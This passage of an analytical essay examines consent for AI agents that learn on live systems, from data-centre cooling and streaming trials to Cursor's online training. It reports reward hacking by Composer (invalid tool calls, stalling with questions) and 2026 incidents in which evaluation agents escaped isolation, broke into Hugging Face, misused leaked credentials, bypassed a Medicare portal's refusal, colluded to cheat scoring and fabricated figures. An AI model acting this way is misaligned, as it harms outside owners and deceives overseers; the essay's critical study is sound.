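Valid consent requires an override like this so that the customer can withdraw. The customer must hold the switch or be able to reach someone who does, at any hour. Suppose the clinic's rooms become too warm at 11 p.m. The night manager needs to know that the agent is in control that day, or they will probably assume a chiller has broken. If the manager can only leave a message with a supplier whose office opens at eight, the clinic can't stop the agent until morning.

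An override also does not show that the customer agrees to what the agent is doing. A manager who never uses it may be satisfied, or may not know that the agent is exploring.

### When the developer owns the plant

Google develops the agent for its own data centres, owns the plant and employs the people who run it. Its first AI cooling system, from 2016, only recommended actions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers decided whether to carry them out, so in effect they gave explicit consent to each action taken.

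*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly, with new settings every five minutes. The change came from feedback from the operators, who found that carrying out recommendations by hand took too much effort and wanted the same savings without it. They now consented in advance instead of case by case, and they knew the system well from having used it.

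The operators defined the safety limits, and a local control system checked each instruction against a second set of limits before carrying it out. The software also discarded low-confidence actions, and operators could switch from AI control back to the on-site rules at any time. Google deliberately kept the agent to a narrow range of settings, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Operators who approved the first range have not approved a wider one.

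Gasparik and colleagues report that the savings rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months, relative to the plant's historical performance. A historical comparison is weaker evidence than an alternating-day comparison, and the figures come from a company blog post. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) repeats the criticism that Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving lacked peer review and reproducibility.

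It is also disputed whether the 2018 system used RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as RL without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. For consent, the label matters less than whether the system takes some actions to learn from them. Google's announcement does not mention deliberate exploration.

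*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google experiment in which an agent did explore, making random changes on a live server floor for three hours. The agent controlled the fan speed and water valve of several dozen air-handling units, the machines that blow cold air towards the servers. It moved each control up or down by a random amount every 30 seconds, for a total of 360 rounds. Each control had to stay within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The team also capped the size of each change, because large changes can wear out the hardware.

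The agent used the results to build a model of the floor and then controlled it with that model. To find out whether the random changes had been necessary, Lazic and colleagues built two more models and let each control the floor for about a day:

| What the model learned from | Average cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110 |
| One week of the old controllers' records | 118 |
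| Three hours of the agent's best guesses, without exploration | 140 |

The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only the times when conditions were close to their targets. The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of random changes, but the old controllers, like the engineers' rules for antenna tilt, had varied their settings too little. The best version of the agent could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with those controllers. That estimate comes from short tests, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would require longer ones.

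A three-hour trial is much easier to consent to than one that explores in 5% of decisions for three months. Staff can choose a quiet afternoon, watch the sensors throughout and know when the trial will end. But three hours cannot cover every kind of weather or equipment fault, and Lazic and colleagues note that long-term operation may require further exploration. An agreement for three hours of exploration should therefore specify who can start another round.

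Lazic and colleagues describe no approval procedure, but they thank Daniel Fuenffinger, whom Google's announcement quotes as one of its data-centre operators, so operating staff evidently took part. Since Google owned all the equipment at risk, a formal agreement between its researchers and its operators might have added little. But Google's data centres also run services such as Search and Gmail, and the users of those services, who would notice if servers overheated, had no part in the decision.

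### Learning from a data centre's records

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that trial and error in a data centre may cause overheating and server shutdowns. The researchers therefore trained their agent on models built from recorded data before giving it control of the real system.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained an agent for a commercial data centre in China entirely on the centre's records, without a simulator. The records had the same weakness as Google's, so the team built knowledge of the building and of physics into their model. The model links each temperature sensor to the cooling units near it. Its predictions must also be consistent forwards and backwards in time, as basic physical laws are, which makes it less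 likely to learn accidental patterns. In training, the agent lost reward for using energy and for letting temperatures rise above a safety threshold, and a separate penalty kept it close to the recorded actions.

The agent then controlled cooling units in two server rooms for over 2,000 hours in total between January and December 2024. Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operational limits. Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the authors, helped fund the work and supported the trials.

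The savings are well supported, but the evidence for the upper end, 21%, is weaker. That figure comes from a single 24-hour run in November, which the team compared with two days under the old controllers in May. In a fairer test of lasting performance, the agent ran four units for two weeks in June, and then the old controllers took over again for the next two weeks. The agent used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the cold aisles below the 25°C limit.

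As with the tilt trial in Malaga, the lack of violations is weak evidence about rare failures. At 95% confidence, 2,000 hours without a violation would still be compatible with an average of one every four weeks.

### Whether offline training removes the need for consent

An agent trained offline takes no exploratory actions on the owner's plant while it learns, but its first run there is still a trial, as it is on a mobile network.

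The data centre's operator approved that first run in stages. At first it let the agent control only 4 of the 11 units in a room. After good results, it let the agent control 6, and later all 11. While the agent controlled only 4 units, the other 7 could probably have made up for some of its mistakes. That margin was gone once the agent controlled the whole room, which is also when it saved the most energy. The operator was therefore right to approve each stage separately.

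Zhan and colleagues also have direct evidence that offline training can produce an unsafe policy. They could not risk comparing methods in the commercial data centre, so they built a small test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They tested several controllers there for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. Their own agent never exceeded the limit. CQL, a widely used offline RL method, saved energy but performed poorly on temperature safety. An owner therefore cannot tell whether an agent is safe just from knowing that the supplier trained it offline.

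Checking an agent against old records may not reveal the problem either. Luo and colleagues found that their early models predicted the plant's energy use well, even though the predictions didn't depend on the agent's settings at all. The old controller rarely changed many of those settings, so a model could predict accurately without learning their effects. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when cooling demand is low and less when it is high. The team decided whether to install a model mainly by its average score on these tests. An owner could ask to see the results before giving permission.

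Even then, Luo and colleagues got better results when they ignored the old controller's records and trained the agent only on data it had produced while running the plant. Each day they retrained it offline on all the data it had produced so far, and between retrainings it explored in the building.

If the agent is trained offline, using only the old controller's records, the owner therefore does not have to agree to exploratory actions. The owner still has to decide how many machines the agent may control at first, what temperatures are acceptable and who can stop the agent. If the supplier later retrains the agent, the owner should be able to approve the new version or set conditions it must meet.

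Owners may also want to understand how the agent works before they agree. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a study of the Frontier supercomputer, argues that operators would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser in a facility of that scale. It proposes small adjustments that operators can audit.

### Deployments in 2026

RL for cooling is now spreading to data centres that train AI models. In March 2026 Phaidra (2026), which supplies cooling software, announced results from an RL agent it had tested in live production at the cloud company CoreWeave and on an NVIDIA computing cluster. When a large job starts, thousands of processors heat up within seconds, but a conventional controller takes three to five minutes to respond. The agent watches the processors' power use and adjusts the cooling before the temperature rises. Phaidra claims this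 reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. It is now extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres.

These figures come from the supplier's press release. Phaidra calls the agent "self-learning" but does not say whether it explores on live equipment, who can override it or what CoreWeave's customers know about it. Those customers could be affected, because processors that get too hot slow down to prevent damage, so any job running on them takes longer.

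The agent may also make its fallback, the conventional controller, less effective. Operators usually keep the cooling water colder than necessary as a safety margin, and Phaidra promotes the agent as a way to run it warmer. If the agent then fails, the conventional controller has to handle sudden heat without that margin. An operator that relies on switching back should first test the conventional controller at the new water temperature.

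Other companies are still at the trial stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a joint trial, due to start in July, of software that predicts the servers' temperatures and adjusts the cooling. The companies hope to sell the system. The report does not say that the software uses RL.

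## Streaming and coding services: learning from users during normal use

A supplier that wants to train an agent on a cooling plant can discuss the limits with the plant's manager. An online service that learns from people while they watch videos or write code may have millions of users, so it cannot have that discussion with each of them. Puffer, Stanford University's streaming site, told its viewers that they were taking part in a study. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its models on users' reactions and relies mainly on its terms of service and privacy settings.

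### A trial that viewers knew about

Puffer is a free website that streams six American television channels. Researchers use it to compare *bitrate controllers*, software that adjusts the picture quality during playback. Puffer cuts each programme into pieces of about two seconds and encodes each piece in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The controller picks one version of each piece. A larger file gives a better picture but takes longer to arrive. The viewer's buffer holds at most 15 seconds of video, and playback stalls if it runs empty.

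Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, compared five controllers in a randomised trial. Each time someone opened the player, Puffer randomly assigned a controller to that session without telling the viewer which one. Between January 2019 and February 2020, 63,508 people watched 38.6 years of video. The main trial ran for eight months of that period, and its analysis covers 637,189 streams.

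Viewers accepted Stanford's *Terms of Participation* by using the site. The terms explained the purpose of the research, listed the data Puffer would collect and stated that the site "will experiment with different algorithms". Only adults in the United States could take part, and they could stop at any time. A Stanford review board decided that Puffer was not human-subjects research, but the team still told viewers that it was a study. Viewers could know about the trial without knowing which controller they had, so a service that wants unbiased results does not have to hide the trial.

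The terms promised no benefit, but they also did not mention that some controllers might be much worse than others. The team tested which parts of its own controller mattered by running versions with a part removed. One of these versions stalled five times as much as the full version, which at the full version's usual rate means about 23 seconds of stalling per hour instead of 5.

Viewers with slow connections bear most of this risk. They accounted for 14% of the viewing time and 83% of the stalled time, so they lost about 30 times as much of each hour to stalls as everyone else. This is a minor harm for free television, but a sentence about it in the terms would have let them decide for themselves whether to accept it.

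### Why practice in a simulator was not enough

One of the five controllers, Pensieve, was an RL agent that other researchers had designed and trained in simulation. Earlier work had reported improvements of 12% to 25% with it. For Puffer, Yan and colleagues consulted its designers, trained six versions of the agent on simulated videos and recorded connection speeds, and used the best one. BBA, the simplest of the other four controllers, chooses each video version by a fixed rule based on how full the buffer is.

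| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Planning with learned forecasts | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Planning with simple forecasts | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Fixed rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | RL agent trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious planning | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

A higher quality score means the picture matches the original more closely. Pensieve had a worse picture than BBA. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error, which was at least ±13% for each controller even after 2.5 years of viewing.

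The comparison is a little unfair to Pensieve. Its reward was based on bitrate, which the team could not replace with picture quality, while the other controllers had data on the picture quality of every version they could choose. But a similar agent also brought only a small benefit in a test at Facebook. Yan and colleagues report in a 2019 preprint of their study that it raised bitrate by 1.6%, with no significant change in stalls over 30 million streams.

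Fugu, the team's own controller, provides the clearest evidence for learning from real use. Its neural network forecasts how long each version will take to arrive, and a conventional planner uses the forecasts to choose one. The team trained one copy of the network in an emulator, which imitates internet connections, and another on data from Puffer's viewers. According to the preprint, the emulator-trained copy did far worse on the real site than every other controller in the test. The copy trained on viewer data was the only controller to beat BBA on both measures. The two copies had the same design, so the difference must come mostly from the training.

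Fugu's network learned by supervised learning rather than RL. It made a forecast, the piece of video arrived, and training reduced the error. It could use records from any controller and did not need to experiment on viewers. Puffer therefore supports training on data from real use, but it did not test an RL agent that explores on real users.

An RL agent would learn less from such records because, as with antenna tilt, they show only what earlier controllers chose. Researchers usually replay recorded connection speeds in a simulator instead. Yan and colleagues retrained an existing controller on speeds recorded at Puffer, and it performed about as well as before. A connection's speed depends partly on what the controller sends over it, so a replay can be wrong as soon as the agent chooses differently from the recorded controller.

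Live RL would avoid this problem, but it needs a lot of traffic to detect the effect of a small change in behaviour. Only 4% of Puffer's streams stalled, so the measurements are noisy. The preprint estimates that it takes about two years of viewing to tell apart two controllers whose performance differs by 15%. Puffer had about 60 streams running at a time, so a single comparison would have taken all its traffic for 12 days, and RL needs many comparisons. The team understands that YouTube has over 50 million streams running at once, which would provide two years of viewing in little more than a second. Live RL is therefore most practical for the largest services, which are also the least able to ask each user individually for consent.

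### How Cursor's Tab learns

Cursor has enough traffic for live RL. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and they press the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Acceptance becomes reward through a simple scoring rule. In Jain's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

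0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making only suggestions that users would accept more than a quarter of the time. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

Cursor trains the model with a *policy gradient* method. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and each update makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. Write s for the state of the user's code, a for the suggestion, R for the reward and θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The update follows the average of

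R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

where ∇ log π is the direction in which to change θ to make suggestion a more likely. A positive reward moves the model in that direction and a negative one moves it away.

The average has to come from the current model's own suggestions. After an update, the old suggestions can't be used, so Cursor has to release the new model to users before it can calculate the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. If every request went to the newest version, each round would involve 25 to 33 million requests.

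Cursor's training method depends on users working with unfinished versions of the model, so Cursor could not get the same training by finishing the model before releasing it. Consent therefore depends on whether users have agreed to work with unfinished versions, as well as to the use of their data.

Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, the new model interrupted users less while giving them about the same amount of useful help.

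A programmer may accept a suggested line that has a subtle bug. The example rule gives that line the same 0.75 reward as a correct one, and doesn't take the reward back when the bug appears a week later.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads and changes files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why Cursor had begun to train it on live use too. They argue that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer well, but not the programmer using it.

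A simulator can also mislead because models can sometimes tell it from a real environment and behave differently in it, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast on an investor's website. If he is right, good behaviour in the simulator is weak evidence of good behaviour with users.

Each round of live training has five steps:

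1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust the model's internal weights.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version "behind Auto", the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

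The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get a new version four or five times a day. Cursor does not publish the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, which is too soon to show whether the code still works a month later.

The tests in step 4 matter because no person could review every version thoroughly at this pace. They also have to be very reliable. If one in every 100 versions that passed them were bad, users would receive a bad version about every three weeks. The next release might correct it within hours, but only if the fault lowers the reward or somebody notices it.

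For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All the figures for Tab and Composer come from Cursor. The company does not report the number of users, a margin of error, or whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. Small improvements can be real with this much traffic, but outsiders cannot check them. An edit can also stay in the code because the user never looked at it closely.

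### When the model exploits its reward

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which training taught Composer to earn a better reward by giving users worse help.

The first concerned tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a completed task earns a reward of 1, a failed task earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a certain task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call removes the example from training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

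The second case was harder to spot. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor could not penalise every clarifying question, since some are useful. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

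Tab similarly gets zero reward for doing nothing, which works as intended because the user did not ask for a suggestion and may prefer not to get one. But a Composer user has asked for work, so the same zero reward encourages the model to avoid doing it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to detect. In a simulator, a model that uses an exploit gets a higher score, whereas real users complain or stop using the result, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. Exploits also occur outside live training. In a later post on Composer 2.5, Cursor reports that training on large numbers of artificial tasks led to unexpected ones.

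The argument is good as far as detection goes, but it leaves out the effect on users. An exploit in a simulator wastes computing time, while one in live training wastes the time of someone with a deadline, who probably assumes that the model is just having trouble with the task. The argument also depends on users noticing the exploit. They quickly notice a needless question, but code that looks right and contains a security hole may earn a good reward for months.

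### What the terms of service cover

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, the company does not train AI models on a user's content unless the user has explicitly agreed. "Content" includes what the user enters and the suggestions Cursor returns. The *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates the terms 3 September 2026.

This clause covers the training that Jain describes, because the update formula requires the user's code, s, and the suggestion, a, both of which are content. Cursor therefore needs explicit agreement from everyone whose reactions it trains on in this way.

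Zed, a rival code editor, also requires an explicit opt-in, but GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train on inputs and outputs unless the user opts out. If the user opts out later, GitHub stops collecting data from then on, but this does not undo any earlier training.

Cursor's terms are less clear about comparisons between versions. They allow the company to improve the service using "usage data", meaning logs and other information about how customers interact with it. Usage data excludes content, but it could include the fact that a user pressed Tab. If so, Cursor could compare the acceptance rates of two versions among people who have refused training, without keeping any of their code.

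### Opting out of training but not of the trial

Cursor users who refuse training protect their code, but they can still be given experimental models. No clause on training, usage data or changes to the service exempts them from this. The terms let Cursor modify the service at any time without notice, and that permission seems broad enough to cover a new model every five hours.

A mobile operator cannot exempt a single phone from a change in its cell's transmit power. Online services cannot use this reason to deny users an opt-out, because they can run different versions for different users at the same time, as Puffer did with its controllers and Cursor does in its A/B tests. Cursor could therefore keep anyone who opts out on a version that has already been in use for, say, a week.

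Those users would probably lose little. At Puffer, versions of Fugu up to 11 months old performed as well as the version the team retrained every day. Coding models improve much faster than forecasts of download times, so an 11-month-old Composer would be a poor substitute, but a week is a short delay. Keeping a second version running would take Cursor some money and effort.

The terms contain a better form of consent for other experimental features. Cursor must clearly label "beta services" as beta, early access or something similar, and users may choose whether to use them. A model behind Auto that is still in live training has no such label. Cursor could reply that each version has passed its tests and is an ordinary release, but that description fits a finished product with occasional improvements better than a version released partly to find out how users react to it.

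Schneider (2025) notes in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added a clause in June 2025 that makes users bear all risks of using its suggestions. The terms also limit Cursor's total liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the customer's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. If a faulty edit takes an online shop down for a day, its owner may recover very little. The shop's customers would also be affected, though they never agreed to Cursor's terms.

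### Whether an employer can agree for its staff

Many programmers use Cursor because their employer has bought it. If the employer has a master services agreement with Cursor, that agreement replaces the public terms for work use. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* also does not apply to accounts that an employer provides, and the employer's contract with Cursor determines what happens to the data instead.

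An employer can reasonably agree to training on the code itself, because it usually owns the code and can judge the risk to its business and negotiate limits. An individual employee is in a weaker position to agree, because Cursor's public terms require users to have the rights to whatever they enter. A programmer who allows training from a personal account may be sharing code that belongs to someone else.

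Employers can also make the choice for all their staff. *Cursor*, a 2025 guide from the consultancy Equal Experts, explains that Cursor automatically enforced Privacy Mode, which keeps code out of training, for business accounts, while individuals on the free and Pro plans had to switch it on themselves. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the British government's environment department, explains the privacy settings to staff. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor has since changed these settings. It removed the strictest older mode in June 2026 and now requires an administrator to opt in before staff can use models whose providers retain data.

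Privacy Mode may cause the reward to miss faults that mainly affect business users. If Cursor excludes business accounts from training but sends them the same new versions, the reward reflects only other users' reactions. A fault that appears mainly in a bank's old accounting code, for example, would annoy the bank's programmers without lowering the reward.

The employer's agreement is a weaker justification for harms to its staff. Suppose a company measures its programmers by the number of tasks they finish each week, and a new version of Composer starts asking needless questions. The programmers lose time and look less productive, although only their employer agreed to the tool and they cannot easily refuse to use it. The employer can consent to risks to its code, but it should at least tell its staff that the model changes during the day and take this into account when it assesses their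 work.

The issue will matter more if Cursor trains separate models for individual organisations, which Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring. An employer could then agree to a trial on its staff, with limits that suit its code. But each model would have fewer users to learn from, so each programmer's reactions would influence it more, and each programmer would probably have to put up with more of its mistakes.

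### Can using the service count as consent?

The case for implied consent is strongest for Tab. A bad suggestion distracts the user only briefly, and they can dismiss it by continuing to type. Few users would want to approve a new model 12 times a day. Users also expect online software to change, and most will benefit from the improvements. Anyone who dislikes the results can switch to another editor. If such small effects required signed consent, people would soon sign without reading, so their signatures would be weak evidence of consent.

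This case gets weaker as the software does more by itself. Composer can change many files at once. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad edit once they find it, but a command that deletes a database may be impossible to undo. Cursor's terms cover a feature that runs suggested code without review. The company must label this feature, and the user must switch it on. Users who do so accept all the risks, but they may not know that the model generating the commands is only a few hours old.

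Even for Tab, the main objection is that users may not know about the training, and people can only consent through their conduct to something they are aware of. Cursor has described its live training openly on its blog, including the embarrassing parts, but a programmer can use the editor every day without reading the blog. A user who agreed to training may also have expected Cursor to study their old code, not to run an experimental model in their editor. The freedom to leave is also of little use to someone who blames their own unclear instructions for the model's poor results.

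Changes to the terms have the same weakness. Cursor announces material changes by updating the date at the top of the page, and continued use counts as acceptance. A user who last read the terms in 2025 and kept using Cursor has therefore accepted every change since then, at least contractually.

Puffer shows that telling people is cheap. Cursor could put a notice like this beside the model setting:

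> Auto may use a model that is still learning from users' reactions and changes several times a day. Each version passes automated tests, but some may be worse than the one before. "Stable" uses a version that has been in use for at least a week.

If a programmer has that notice and a working "Stable" option, it would be reasonable to treat their continued use of Auto as consent to small, reversible mistakes. For commands that run without review, Cursor could make "Stable" the default and ask users to opt in to anything newer.

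## AI agents that reached outsiders' systems without permission in 2026

Cursor's users have at least accepted its terms, but in 2026 AI agents got into computer systems whose owners had no agreement with the agents' developers. These agents were language models that could run commands and use software tools. Most were working on a test question and looked for the answer in systems they had no permission to enter.

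Few of the known cases involved exploration in the RL sense. In an evaluation, the developer measures what the model can do without changing it, whereas RL training changes the model. An intrusion harms the system's owner equally in either setting, but a rule that covers only training doesn't address intrusions during evaluations.

| System reached | What the agents were doing | Harm found | Notice |
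|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Evaluation, July | Access to production systems, four private code repositories copied | To the company on 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Evaluation, June | Non-public files read, no sign of access to patient records | To the agency on 10 September |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | Misconfigured evaluations, from April | Unauthorised access, a harmful program on 15 systems | To the public on 30 July |
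| An outside chatbot | RL training, 20 September | None reported | To the public by 25 September |

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents had to work on isolated virtual computers, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them found a way onto the internet and looked for answers on other companies' systems. The main intrusion was into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report dates it to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

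Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face. An owner with weaker security might not have known about the intrusion until then.

The agents also used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and had leaked onto the internet. One agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Even if Hugging Face had agreed to the test, its agreement could not have covered these people.

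OpenAI published parts of the agents' written reasoning, some of which concerns permission. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO". It took this as authorisation, although neither agent had the right to permit the attack. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, it was told not to. A few agents refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may affect how much blame the developer deserves, but Hugging Face had still not agreed to the attack.

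The attack did not improve the agents' scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. OpenAI says its software never made the check the agents were trying to get past.

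Although the July intrusion happened in an evaluation, RL training probably contributed to it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond a task's limits became more frequent during an RL run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced these attempts. The technical report also describes an earlier case, on 13 May, in which an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's leaked credential to look for a missing file. This was far less harmful than the July intrusion, but the user had not agreed to it either.

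The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for independent investigations that could trace such behaviour to particular RL runs. The August review could not do this thoroughly because OpenAI had limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, after the training runs of May and June.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending requested data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregated figures from Australia's public health insurance. The portal refused the request, and the agent found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email that the agent had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI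 found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Reports differ on whether the agent was in training. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation". BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise but also reports that OpenAI described it as an evaluation. OpenAI's description is more likely to be right.

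Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
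| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |

The agency therefore learned of the intrusion 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. The company told ITPro that it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without the email.

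Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which is fair as to the data, since the agent apparently took nothing sensitive. But researchers lost access to the portal, and the agency's analysts had to spend days, and at least one night, working out what the agent had done.

### Why a testing contract cannot give an outsider's consent

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic among the developers that reported such incidents months after they occurred.

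A laboratory may hire another company to build or run its evaluations, and their contract may specify what the agent is allowed to attack. Suppose a testing company sets up ten computers and permits an agent to break into all of them. This consent is valid because the company owns the computers. But a configuration error lets the agent reach an eleventh computer, which belongs to a dental practice. The testing company cannot permit that intrusion, however broadly the contract is worded, because it has no rights over the computer.

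The contract may still settle who pays for the damage, but compensating the dentist does not mean the dentist consented to the intrusion. The dentist might have refused at any price because of the patients' records. The testing company is also a poor proxy for the dentist, because it is paid to provide a demanding test, while the dentist gains nothing from the test and wants the computer to keep working.

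The agent may reveal a flaw that a criminal would otherwise have found, but the dentist benefits only if someone reports it to them quickly. The Medicare portal stayed online for 88 days after OpenAI's agent found the flaw. An owner who wants to find flaws can also hire a tester, choose a quiet day and make a backup first.

A contract can usefully assign the work of preventing and reporting an escape. It can require the testing company to check the isolation before every run and to record which outside systems the agent contacted. It should also name the person who will call an outsider if the isolation fails.

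### What a public website permits

Anyone who puts up a public website accepts ordinary visits, including visits by software. OpenAI's agents also used three other Australian government sites, and Marles described that activity as "entirely normal" because they had seen only public information. The same was true of the Medicare portal until it blocked a request, because the owner's implied consent covered only the requests the portal answered. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this point when he said that the blocks had told the agent "no".

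In 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Wikis exist for people to edit, so a single post by a stranger might have been within the owners' implied permission, but it is hard to argue that they had agreed to thousands from AI agents.

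In June, the moderators began deleting the pages, which made it clear that they objected. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent responded by posting a workaround to a backup page for other agents to find. A person who did that would know they were no longer welcome. OpenAI acknowledged the episode in September, after outside researchers had made it public.

Leaked credentials raise a similar question, because anyone can find them. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six incidents. In one, a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed key to an online service, used it without authorisation, and invented the figures when it still could not get them. An owner who exposes a key by mistake has not consented to its use, and a developer that treats the mistake as consent leaves careless owners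 with the least protection.

### Permission given in advance to security testers

Owners can permit strangers to test their systems by publishing a *vulnerability-disclosure policy*, which lists the systems outsiders may test, the kinds of test they may use and where to send the results. This is a form of predefined consent, because the owner decides what testers may do without knowing who they will be. In the United States, a 2020 government directive, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, requires federal civilian agencies to publish such policies and to promise not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow them.

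Under vulnerability disclosure policies, testers are typically expected to stop once they have proven a flaw, leave the data alone and report promptly. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met none of these expectations. The Medicare agent did less, but OpenAI's report took nearly three months. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs, much as an independent researcher would have done. The existence of such an inbox does not by itself authorise anyone to look for flaws.

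OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy explains how the company reports flaws that it finds in other people's software, including those found by AI agents. The policy covers only what OpenAI promises to do after finding a flaw. It cannot give an agent permission to test someone else's live system, because only the system's owner can do that.

If an agent breaks a copy of a program that OpenAI runs on its own servers, the program's maker loses nothing and may learn of a flaw. In July, OpenAI's agents disabled its copy of Artifactory, a program it used to supply them with software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker, JFrog, within about a day of finding the damage. At Hugging Face, however, the agents exploited flaws on live servers that other people were using.

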